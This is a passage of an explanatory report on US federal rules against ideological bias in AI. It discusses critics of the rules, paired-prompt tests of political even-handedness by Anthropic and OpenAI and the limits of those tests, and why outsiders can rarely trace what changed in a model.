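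Critics object for different reasons. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". Hickok (2026) argues that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely examines existing contracts. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a draft of GSA's AI clause, including its "unbiased AI principles".

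Part of the difficulty is that the order's definition of DEI includes both discrimination by race or sex and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A tester can check for discrimination with counterfactual pairs. But if a model explains a racial pay gap partly by discrimination, some readers will consider the answer accurate and others ideological, and no paired test can settle that. OMB's version of the neutrality principle omits the order's words "such as DEI", so it sounds more even-handed, but it is no easier to apply.

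### Testing political even-handedness

OMB's memo mentions testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. These are counterfactual pairs in which the political side changes instead of the social group. A tester might ask for one essay supporting a party's health policy and another supporting its rival's, then compare their length, quality and number of caveats.

Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model graded the answers and rated 94 percent of the pairs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a different test. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative, and had a model check the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage or personal political opinions. It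 also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to actual users showed political bias.

Developers can use these tests to compare versions of a model consistently, but each company chose its own topics, criteria and grader. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If a tester asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism in one prompt and evidence that they don't in the other, two equally confident essays would pass the test but violate the order's truthfulness requirement. A good score is also little evidence that a model is free of social bias, because a model can be fair to both political parties and still recommend lower salaries for women.

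### Why outsiders can seldom trace a change

Developers usually publish a model card or system card, which summarises how they trained a model and how it scored on selected tests. OMB requires vendors to supply such documents, along with a usage policy, user guides and a way to report violations. Agencies can choose to ask about post-training, hidden instructions, content filters and the results of bias tests as well. The OMB rules don't require vendors to publish their training examples or the instructions they give to raters. For PALMS, OpenAI's data policy kept 70 of the 80 training examples private.

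An outsider who finds less bias in a new model therefore has many possible explanations. The developer may have changed the pretraining data, model size, examples, raters, hidden instructions or filters, and often changes several at once. Ganguli and colleagues could isolate the effect of preference training because they had copies of the same model from different points in that training. Companies rarely release such copies of their commercial models.

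Tamkin and colleagues couldn't explain Claude 2.0's preferences, even though they worked at the company that made it. They suggested that the raters' views might differ from those of the typical American voter, or that training against racism and sexism had generalised too far. To separate these causes, they would have had to retrain large models under different conditions, which they considered too expensive.
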